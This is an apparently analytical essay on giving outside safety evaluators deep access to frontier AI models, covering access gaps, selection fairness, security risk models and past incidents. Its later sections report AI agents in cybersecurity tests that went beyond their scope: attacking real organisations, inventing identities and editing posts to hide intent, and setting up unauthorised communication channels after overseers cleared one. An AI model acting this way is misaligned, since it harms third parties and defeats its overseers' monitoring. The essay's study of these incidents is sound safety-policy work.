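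Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) shows that even a well-connected group can lack the access it wants. Apollo asks for the same access as a company's internal evaluators. It is now one of four organisations embedded at OpenAI, but its access there is also limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

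### The model access gap

Nardo's post made a broader argument about the difference between the models a leading developer's employees can use and those available to outsiders working to make AI go well. Nardo called this the "model access gap" and listed five things that could cause it, with the most severe first:

1. Non-release, where a developer never sells its best model, or sells it only to partners such as the military.
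2. Deployment lag, where employees get a model months before outsiders.
3. Safeguards that block outsiders' work but don't apply to employees.
4. Cost and rate limits, which stop outsiders from using a model as heavily as employees do.
5. Elicitation techniques, such as fine-tuning, which employees can use to get better performance on their own tasks.

Apollo mostly wants to study models, but Nardo was mainly concerned with using them to speed up safety work. These purposes need different permissions. A group that only wants a fast research assistant doesn't need the model's activations, but a group looking for hidden deception may need them, even if the model is no help with its coding. A commenter on the post thought access for studying models was about as important as access for using them.

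To show how much a delay could matter, Nardo used projections from the AI Futures model, a forecast of how AI will speed up its own development. Each figure is how many times faster software research would go with AI's help.

| Date | Employees with the newest model | Outsiders three months behind | Outsiders six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2? | 1.5? |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
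| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

The question marks are Nardo's. On these figures, employees in June 2028 would work about 1.4 times as fast as outsiders three months behind. By May 2029, they would work about 20 times as fast as outsiders three months behind and about 190 times as fast as outsiders six months behind.

Nobody has measured any of these numbers, and they depend heavily on the assumption that progress is superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Let U(t) be the speed-up from the best model at time t, and δ the delay. The employees' advantage is then

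U(t) / U(t − δ).

If U grew at a constant exponential rate, this ratio would stay the same for any given delay. In the table, however, the speed-up grows 2.7-fold in one three-month period, 9.3-fold in the next and 20-fold in the one after that. If it had kept growing 2.7-fold every three months, outsiders three months behind would still be only 2.7 times slower in May 2029.

The dates also come from the forecast, in which AI outperforms top human experts by February 2029 and reaches superintelligence by May. If those milestones slipped, the rows with the largest gaps would come later or never. The figures also apply to software research. Nardo expected the table to overstate the gap because outsiders do more of the kinds of work that AI speeds up less, and gave a lower range of 2 to 60 times for the employees' future advantage. Even a twofold advantage would matter, since a safety group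 would have to double its staff to make up for it.

Events since July have partly changed the order of the five causes. Nardo gave perhaps a 10% chance that the Mythos generation would be the last that almost anyone could buy, but Anthropic has since put Fable 5.1 and 5.2 on general sale. Nardo did not expect safeguards to contribute much to the gap, partly because no outside safety researchers seemed to be complaining about refusals. Several then complained in the comments. The argument about delays could still prove right, but in late 2026 safeguards are the Lisbon team's most immediate problem.

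Nardo's proposal could also create favouritism. The post excludes the general public and lists dozens of groups that might deserve better access, including METR, Apollo, Redwood, academic laboratories and grantmakers. It also raises the possibility that giving access to only three to five organisations would achieve most of the benefit. If developers did that, the safety community would probably be better off overall, but a new group would have no better access to the best models than before.

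### Money and nationality

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, looked for research support at seven developers. It found credit programmes for outside safety researchers only at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI offered at most $1,000, and Anthropic usually gave the same amount. Three of the other five developers published the weights of their best models, which helps researchers who can afford to run them.

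At Anthropic's price for Fable 5.1, $1,000 buys 20 million output tokens. That is enough for many small studies, but OpenAI gave the investigators of the Hugging Face incident about $400,000 in credits. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing, which would average up to $500,000 for each of the roughly 200 organisations announced by June. Glasswing partners were scanning enormous amounts of code, so they needed more than a typical safety project does. But a small credit grant can't pay for the large-scale agent experiments that would let a newcomer compete with METR.

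Existing funding can help a group get access. *AI labs can boost external safety research* noted that Anthropic gave free API access to some grantees of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. A developer saves time by relying on a funder's judgment, but a group that the funder has turned down then misses out on both the grant and the free access.

Nationality has recently mattered too, mostly because of the US government. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reported that the June export control directive barred all foreign nationals from Fable, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic complied by suspending the model for everyone. The government then allowed US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again before it lifted the controls. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organisations,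 although Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit others. A commenter on Nardo's post wondered whether renting computers in Europe would make it riskier to count on future access. The Lisbon team has the same worry, which even a fair-minded committee at Anthropic could not remove.

### Reasons for choosing familiar groups

Embedded assessors need colleagues who can explain internal systems, and developers don't have enough staff time to provide that for every applicant. They therefore have to select among applicants, but this doesn't justify choosing acquaintances. Limited staff time is also a weak reason to refuse simpler kinds of access, such as an account with fewer safeguards. Anthropic already reviews applications for such accounts from security workers, and it has said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need advanced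 cyber tools.

A group that has handled an unreleased model for two years without a leak is probably a safer choice than a group that has never handled one. Publications are harder to interpret, because better access probably helps a group publish more. A developer could allow for this by comparing what groups achieved with models anyone can use, or by giving newcomers limited trial access before judging them.

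Security is the best reason for developers to limit the number of outside evaluators. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traced the three hacking incidents the company had disclosed in July to a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's test environment. Each additional evaluator adds another environment that could be misconfigured.

Admitting more groups adds less to the risk of a breach when many organisations already have the model. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance per year of a serious breach, independently of the others. Admitting 20 safety groups to a model nobody else has would raise the chance of at least one breach from zero to 18%. If 200 organisations already had the model, the same 20 groups would raise it from 87% to 89%. Real groups differ in their security, and a small research group may well be easier to steal from than a large company.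 Even so, a developer that has shared a model with 200 companies can't reasonably turn away every safety group merely because it would add to the number of organisations with access.

### Ways to make selection fairer

Published criteria would reduce the advantage of having personal connections. A developer could say which kinds of research qualify, what security it requires and how long a decision takes, and give rejected applicants a reason. The Lisbon team would then know that access existed and which requirements it didn't meet. But Glasswing shows that a developer can state its criteria openly and still exclude a whole field, so the criteria would have to include safety research as a qualifying purpose.

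A lottery among qualified applicants would weaken the advantage of past access. If 40 groups met the security and quality standards for ten places, a well-known group would have the same 25% chance as a new one. The British Academy already allocates some research grants this way. Developers would need to keep urgent evaluations out of the draw so that chance doesn't decide who checks a dangerous model before release. Because selection would be random, researchers could also compare the later publications of winners and losers to find out how much access itself had contributed.

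Shared secure facilities would spread fixed costs across research groups. If ten groups used one facility that cost $1 million a year, each would pay $100,000 on average, and a public or philanthropic funder could cover the smaller groups' share. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, already does something similar for computing. Its *Compute Cluster* describes free use of 80 A100 chips for safety research, with eligibility rules and an application process. Researchers can run open models on such a cluster, but they would need a developer's cooperation to study a closed one there. Apollo has suggested protected, isolated environments for the most sensitive tests. Sharing such an environment would spare a small team most of the cost of security, though the developer or the facility's operator would still decide which teams could use it.

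## The argument that any deep tier is too dangerous

Fairer selection would let more groups in. Other critics think outsiders should not have deep access at all, however fairly a developer chooses them. Their worry is proliferation, the spread of a dangerous model, or of the knowledge to rebuild it, to people the developer never meant to have it. The argument runs as follows:

1. The strongest models could help someone do very large harm.
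2. Nobody can recall a stolen model or a leaked method.
3. Every organisation with deep access gives thieves another place to break in.
4. The available controls do not reduce that risk enough.
5. What outsiders learn through deep access is not worth the risk that remains.
6. So developers should not give outsiders deep access.

The premise about harm has become easier to defend. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US National Security Agency (NSA) about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Any intelligence service would want to steal such work.

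Theft of a model's weights, like their open release, is permanent. The American research organisation RAND (2024) studied how to protect weights and found that a thief who has them needs little more than knowledge of the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and money for the computing power to run it.

A stolen model loses value as other developers catch up. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, two years after a theft, another developer could train an equally good model with about an eighth of the computing power the original needed. The thief still gets a head start, which could be disastrous if the model helps design a biological weapon, but much less serious if it only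 finds software flaws that defenders are about to fix.

### Who makes the argument

Hardly anyone defends the argument in its absolute form. The people who come closest usually want fewer outsiders or much stronger security.

In spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. An administration official cited security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The official did not ask Anthropic to cut off the organisations that already had the model. The concern about computing power was unrelated to proliferation. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, and other officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity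 than its competitors. Anthropic went ahead with a larger expansion in June.

The NSA's worries about encryption are closer to the pure security argument. VandeHei writes that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work, and that the government asked the companies to pause it. But a pause also stops the developer's own researchers, so the request was not specifically an argument against outsiders. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the agency is considering limits on what commercial users can do, along with security clearances for sensitive cryptography research, which would admit people after checking them.

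Brammer (2023) made a more general version of the case in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, placing models on a seven-step scale from fully closed to fully open and concluding that the risk of malicious use rises with access. The conclusion rests partly on the judgment of an expert working group. Outsiders can download a model only from the fifth step up. Most deep access for evaluators falls below that step, because the developer keeps the weights on its own servers.

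Some of the security experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them fell sharply, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Even with that cut, outside evaluators could still do a lot of deep testing without authority to handle the weights.

### Four dangers that depend on different access

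"Deep access" covers permissions that have little in common. Someone trying to steal a model's weights would need different permissions from someone trying to learn how the developer trained it.

| Danger | What makes it possible | What a ban on deep access for outsiders would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | A copy outside the developer's servers, or a way to read all the weights | Theft from the developer itself |
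| Leakage of methods | Documents, code, meetings and conversations | Leaks from the developer's own staff |
| Misuse through queries | A model with weak, missing or beatable safeguards | Jailbreaks by ordinary customers |
| Compromised credentials | A stolen login, which gives the thief whatever the account's owner could do | Stolen customer and employee accounts |

Copies matter most for the theft of weights. RAND warns that a developer can secure its main system thoroughly and still lose the model if a less secure copy exists. An evaluator who downloads the weights creates such a copy, while one who runs experiments on the developer's servers does not. Distillation is a slower way to copy a model, and it requires a very large number of ordinary queries but no deep access.

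Methods are harder to contain than weights because they exist in code, documents and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that methods can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND identified 44 ways to obtain them, compared with 38 ways to attack weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. An evaluator who studies a model's activations over a remote connection may learn little about how the company trained it, while an embedded assessor who reads internal reports and talks to researchers may learn a great deal without access to the weights.

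Someone with query access can misuse a model without stealing it. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. The developer can close the account when it notices the misuse, but it cannot take back instructions the evaluator has already copied.

### The RUSI taskforce and its matrix

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has made the most detailed attempt to match types of access to dangers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three online workshops, held between October and December 2025, and separate consultations, which together involved 39 experts. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. The study covers closed models and private evaluators, but not government regulators.

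Google paid for the project. RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce* lists members from Google and Google DeepMind, and from METR, Irregular and other evaluation groups, and says the meetings were closed and by invitation. Developers benefit if security looks like a good reason to refuse access, and evaluators benefit if the risks look manageable. Outsiders cannot tell how the two sides settled their differences, but they can check much of the reasoning, because Hurel and colleagues briefly explain each rating and cite research for many of them.

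The taskforce sorted the risks into seven categories:

- Model theft: someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about the training process to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model, for instance by planting a backdoor.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone gets around the safeguards without changing the model.
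- Accidental exposure: a mistake reveals sensitive information.
- Credential compromise: someone steals an authorised user's login.
- Access persistence: an account still works after the evaluation has ended, and someone exploits it.

Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible result of the others. They then rated how far each type of access contributes to each risk:

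| Access to | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, to read | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, to change | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Settings such as system prompts | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
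| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools and software | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

A "high" rating here means that the access is a primary mechanism for the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. It doesn't mean that the attack is likely or would do great damage.

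The taskforce considered permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous type of access, and it was the only type with a high rating for weaponisation. Querying was among the least dangerous types overall, but it got a high rating for jailbreaks. Every paying customer can send queries, so a ban on deep tiers would not reduce the risk of jailbreaks.

Some of the rows combine very different arrangements. The row for reading internals covers both an evaluator who sees a few activations and one who can read every weight, but only the second could steal the model. The row for changing internals includes fine-tuning, but if an evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers and the developer deletes it afterwards, the evaluator cannot plant a backdoor in the model that customers use. The high rating for manipulation is too pessimistic for that case.

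Hurel and colleagues conclude that outside access calls for "not a blanket restriction but a shared, risk-informed framework". The variation in their ratings supports this, since a single rule for all deep access would treat a few log-probabilities like a full set of weights. But someone who favours a ban could accept every rating and still consider the high-rated risks intolerable. The matrix can't settle that disagreement because it gives only one rating for each combination, with none for the risk left after controls. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and want evaluators and developers to collect data to test them.

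### How risk grows with the number of organisations

Suppose again that each organisation has an independent 1% chance per year of a compromise, in which an intruder gains whatever access the organisation has. The chance of at least one compromise among n organisations is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

That comes to about 5% for 5 organisations, 18% for 20 and 63% for 100. The probability also grows with time, reaching 63% for 20 organisations that keep their access for five years. Nobody has measured the 1%, but the calculation explains why a security official might accept a handful of evaluators and object to a hundred.

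Real organisations share weaknesses. They may all reach the model through the same gateway, or use the same software to store passwords. Imagine that half of each organisation's 1% comes from a flaw common to all of them and half from its own mistakes. The formula becomes 1 − 0.995ⁿ⁺¹, and the totals fall:

| Organisations | All risks independent | Half of each risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 3% |
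| 20 | 18% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 40% |

The totals fall because a shared flaw counts once, however many organisations have it. But a flaw shared by 20 organisations is worth more to an attacker, who will work harder to find it, so the shared part of the risk may rise above half a percent.

Security also varies between organisations, and attackers look for the weakest. Suppose 19 organisations each have a 0.2% chance of being compromised and a twentieth has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one compromise is 13%. Removing the weakest organisation lowers it to under 4%, while removing ten of the others lowers it only to about 12%. A minimum security standard would reduce the risk here far more than a cap on the number of organisations.

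Defenders of outside access often point out that the developer could lose the model too. This reply is weaker than it sounds. If b is the developer's own chance of a compromise and each outsider's chance is p, then n outsiders add

(1 − b) × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

to the total. With a 10% chance at the developer, 20 outsiders at 1% each raise the total from 10% to 26%. They add 16 percentage points, compared with 18 if the developer were perfectly secure. The developer's own weakness makes outsiders' access nearly irrelevant only when b is close to 1.

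The comparison with staff is more favourable to outsiders who work inside the developer's systems. If a developer has 1,000 employees with sensitive access, and each has a 0.01% chance per year of causing a compromise, together they create a yearly risk of about 9.5%. Six evaluators who use the same devices and network, and are as careful as the employees, would raise it by about 0.05 percentage points. METR has six people at Anthropic on roughly these terms. If only 30 people were allowed access to the weights, six more would increase the risk by about a fifth, so the strict experts RAND interviewed would have more reason to object.

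In these figures, an organisation counts as a new point of failure only when it brings its own computers, accounts and habits. A developer can avoid much of the added risk by lending evaluators its own computers and accounts.

### Whether controls reduce the risk enough

Whether security is good enough depends on the attacker. RAND defined five security levels for protecting model weights, based on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

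| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard, approval by several people for sensitive actions |
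| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, specialised hardware for every outside connection |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

RAND judged in 2024 that security level 5 (SL5) was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the measures for SL3 would stop everyone, while others said no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

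If the pessimists are right, a state that badly wants the weights can steal them from the developer whether or not any evaluator has access. That is a reason to worry about building the model, or connecting it to the internet, more than about letting METR test it. The case against giving outsiders access is stronger for moderately capable attackers, because a large company may be able to keep out a criminal syndicate that would easily break into a research group with ten staff and no security team.

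The controls available for outsiders work much better against some dangers than others. The best protection against theft is a remote "de facto white-box" interface, which never releases the weights. The developer can also limit how much data leaves. If the weights take up two terabytes and the interface releases at most one gigabyte a day, copying them would take about five and a half years. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work. Interpretability research can produce huge volumes of activations, so under such a limit evaluators would have to do most of their analysis on the developer's machines.

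A rate limit offers almost no protection for methods, because a page describing a training technique is only a few kilobytes. Even ordinary-looking results can reveal details about a model. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could use log-probabilities to work out details such as its size.

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examined whether encryption could protect remote evaluations. One method, homomorphic encryption, allows calculations on data that stay encrypted throughout, but it was far from ready for large language models. They found trusted execution environments, protected areas of a computer whose contents even its operator can't read, more promising, but did not know whether these could handle models with billions of parameters. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still thought such privacy tools would probably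 need to become more efficient and easier to use before developers could rely on them at scale. A developer can offer a remote interface without these tools by running the evaluator's code on its own servers. It would need them if the evaluator also wanted to hide its tests from the developer.

On-site rooms reduce theft differently, by letting the developer check bags, ban personal devices and escort visitors. Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site evaluation for security but called it "currently unfeasible", mainly because governments might see foreign inspectors as spies. They thought voluntary visits were possible in the meantime, as the embedded assessments of 2026 have since shown. Governments may still suspect foreign evaluators of spying.

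Having evaluators work in a room on site does little to protect a company's methods, and may expose more of them, because evaluators hear conversations and see whiteboards. The standard remedy is compartmentalisation, in which each person learns only part of the information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make it the central principle for protecting methods. But it conflicts with the purpose of an embedded assessment, because an evaluator judging the company's overall risk needs to put the parts together.

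Evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry what they learn at one company to the next. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes "clean teams", whose members can see confidential information but take no part in competitive decisions. An evaluator could adapt the idea by assigning different staff to Anthropic and OpenAI. This would protect both companies, but staff could no longer compare the two companies' risks directly, and a small organisation might not have enough specialists.

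Managed devices, meaning laptops the developer owns and controls, help most against stolen credentials. If a login works only on a company laptop with a physical security key, a thief who tricks an evaluator into revealing a password still can't get in. Hurel and colleagues recommend automatic expiry, so that an account closes when the evaluation ends even if nobody remembers to close it. They also recommend that developers assess an evaluator's security before granting access. These precautions are ordinary and inexpensive, so the case against deep tiers looks weak wherever stolen logins are the main concern.

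Logged read-only access prevents an evaluator from altering the model or a document, but someone who can read all the weights can still copy them. This is why the taskforce rated reading internals as a high theft risk. Logs deter insiders who expect someone to check them, and they help investigators afterwards, but they stop a theft only if an alarm goes off in time. Logs are much more useful against misuse through queries, because planning an attack usually takes many prompts and the developer can interrupt.

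Charnock and colleagues rely on measures borrowed from other industries, including document rooms, temporary accounts and personnel screening. These precedents are encouraging for documents but less convincing for weights, since few industries have a secret that fits on a handful of disks and can do so much harm by itself. However, a remote interface allows testing without the weights leaving the developer's servers. The premise that controls are inadequate is therefore plausible for tiers that include a copy of the weights, but doubtful for most deep testing on the developer's own servers. It is more plausible for embedded assessors, who could leak the developer's methods, although hundreds of employees could leak them too.

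### The cost of dangers that outsiders would have found

A ban on deep access would also leave some dangers unnoticed. Charnock and colleagues explain that when evaluators can use only the public version of a model, safeguards hide its full abilities and rate limits may leave them with too little data. METR needed inside knowledge to find one of the flaws in Anthropic's monitoring.

An opponent can answer that the developer's own staff have this inside knowledge and can run the deep tests themselves. That is partly right. Anthropic's staff, for example, found unspoken evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview without outside help. Giving outsiders deep access therefore helps only if they find things the staff would have missed or kept quiet about. Hurel and colleagues expect some such findings, because fast development and commercial pressure can leave even well-meaning companies with blind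 spots.

Let a be the added yearly chance of a theft, T the harm it would do, r the yearly chance that outsiders prevent a serious failure, and F the harm of that failure. Deep access is worth it if

r × F > a × T.

With five organisations at 1% each, a is about 5%. If r is 2%, the failure would have to be about two and a half times as harmful as the theft to justify the access. If better controls cut each organisation's chance to 0.1%, a falls to 0.5%, and the failure would only have to be a quarter as harmful. Whether giving the same evaluators access is justified can therefore depend on how strong the controls are. Nobody knows the real values, so a confident claim that the benefit can never outweigh the risk needs more evidence than its supporters have produced.

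The benefits of commercial access are a separate matter, because ordinary use of a model doesn't require access to its internals. When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models in June, more than a hundred technology and security executives complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. They had a good point about fixing software, but they were customers who wanted the product back.

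Outside testers can also make theft less likely. RAND's benchmark for SL3 includes attacks on the company's defences by an elite external team with access to its design and code. Suppose a developer has a 10% yearly chance of losing its weights and admits five such organisations, each with a 1% chance of a compromise. If their findings halve the developer's own risk to 5%, the total risk is 9.7%, slightly less than with no outsiders. A developer that takes the security argument seriously therefore has a reason to admit at least some of them.

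## What leaks and testing incidents show

Some outside access has already gone wrong, as would be expected if it is as dangerous as its critics say, but the failures differ in kind. A developer can stop unauthorised queries by closing the account but cannot reverse a leak of weights. A model under test can also do damage by acting outside the test, even if nobody has stolen it or tried to misuse it.

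| Case | Who had access | How deep | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Researchers whom Meta approved | Full weights, to download | Someone shared them publicly |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A contractor's worker | Queries to a restricted model | Unauthorised people used the model |
| METR, March 2026 | A safety evaluator | Queries to public models | Thieves stole a key |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Government testers | Queries with cybersecurity filters off | Agents targeted real people |
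| Irregular, from April 2026 | A commercial testing partner | Queries with reduced safeguards | Agents broke into real organisations |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's own staff | An internal model with reduced safeguards | Agents broke into another company |

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, in February 2023. Researchers at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could apply for access, and Meta let those it approved download the weights under a noncommercial licence. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then download them.

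Once a researcher had downloaded the weights, the main protection left was the researcher's agreement not to share them, so whoever leaked them didn't need to break into Meta's systems. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it couldn't remove the ones on people's own computers.

Within weeks of the leak of Meta's first Llama models, hobbyists were running the smallest one on laptops. In June 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta about the danger of fraud, malware and harassment. Nobody appears to have publicly traced a major attack to the leak. In July Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

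The LLaMA leak strongly supports the premise that nobody can recall a copied model, and it shows that vetting people is a weak control once they hold the weights. It is poor evidence about how much harm a leak would do now, because LLaMA was far less capable than today's restricted models. It is also poor evidence against letting evaluators work on a developer's servers, where they have no file to pass on.

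### A contractor's login and Mythos Preview

In April 2026 a small group in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The group used that person's login, together with information from a data breach at another company, to find the model. They could query it, but there is no report that they obtained its weights.

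Bloomberg's source said that the group had used Mythos regularly since then. It reportedly avoided cybersecurity tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The source also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment. According to Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, three people had gained access, and Anthropic had revoked it by late April. The known harm is small, largely because the intruders chose to limit what they did.

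The breach supports the premise that every organisation with access gives intruders another way in. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, who thought each organisation Anthropic added made a leak more likely and estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies had access. The reasoning is sound, but these intruders came in through a contractor, so a shorter list of partners might not have kept them out. Lindner also said that China must already have got in, which was a guess.

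Ordinary controls might have prevented this breach. If a contractor's account gives access only to the models the contractor is working on, finding another model's location doesn't let them use it. A managed laptop would probably have helped less, because the person with the login belonged to the group. Unlike Meta, Anthropic could at least end the access once it knew about it. But Anthropic first said it was investigating "a report", so it may have learned of the intruders from journalists.

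### Attacks on METR

The contractor in the Mythos case evaluated models, but the reports don't describe it as a safety research group. METR is a safety research group, and it disclosed in August that attackers had targeted it twice that spring (METR, 2026).

In March, thieves stole a key to publicly available models from an application that a METR researcher had put online with a faulty login check. Over three weeks, they used about $600,000 worth of free credits that a developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own evaluations use so many credits and it had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

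In May, hackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff. At about the same time, METR had accidentally left some unpublished data from sensitive models accessible through a flaw in a public website. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. METR found no evidence that the attackers had discovered it.

These incidents are better evidence about safety evaluators than the Mythos breach is. They support the premise that each evaluator is another target, but they also show that controls can limit the loss. METR keeps its keys to non-public models and models without safeguards behind internal barriers. The researcher whose key the thieves stole had no access to those keys. The barriers worked less well in May, when METR found that it had put sensitive data in a database meant for other material. It has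 since hired a security lead and separated its public applications from its internal systems.

### Models that acted beyond their tests

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AI agents were supposed to attack a simulated computer network, but some had started acting against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT‑5.6 Sol.

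In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The institute discovered the activity three days after it began, contained it within about an hour, and found no resulting harm. It planned an independent review by METR.

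To find out what a capable attacker could do with the models, the institute had turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters and given the agents internet access, so the agents had not escaped from a closed environment. It had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran. Mistakes in some instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve without going beyond its scope. But some agents misbehaved even when they had the information they needed, so those mistakes explain only part of what happened.

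Some critics doubted that this was "rogue" behaviour, because the testers had asked the agents to hack. The security expert Bruce Schneier thought it fair to say that the agents had gone beyond what the institute authorised (Schneier on Security, *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The institute had released some of its prompts, which made the dispute easier to judge. OpenAI (2026) says the task prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds, but did not explain how they could use the internet.

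At Irregular, internet access was a mistake. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies in a closed simulation, and their prompts said that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations:

- In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data, and carried on after recognising that the company was real.
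- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Models from OpenAI and Meta also compromised outside organisations while using Irregular's test environments, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic had written the prompt and Irregular had supplied the environment, so the developer was partly at fault.

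Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the problem occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but does not give the total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that outside readers could not disprove anything in Irregular's account, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular also said it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. It did not blame the incidents on this deadline, but developers could give testers more time to check their environments.

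Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found unauthorised access to real organisations in six, or about one in 23,500. The institute's figure was 10 in 122, or about 8%. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access in a small set of hard tests, so the difference between the rates doesn't measure how careful each organisation was. Later agents also reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the 10 runs were not independent. Neither figure predicts what would happen in a different test.

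These incidents support the premises that powerful models can do harm and that existing controls may be too weak. No unauthorised person obtained a model, so the incidents don't show proliferation. None of the seven risk categories in Hurel and colleagues' matrix quite covers a model acting beyond its test. Giving fewer outsiders access would reduce the number of places where this could happen, but live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access would address the cause.

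### Failures inside the developers

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test on OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

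OpenAI had missed earlier signs of trouble. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In early July, the people repairing a system after an outage cleared the message board without realising how significant it was, and testing resumed. Agents then found another way to communicate.

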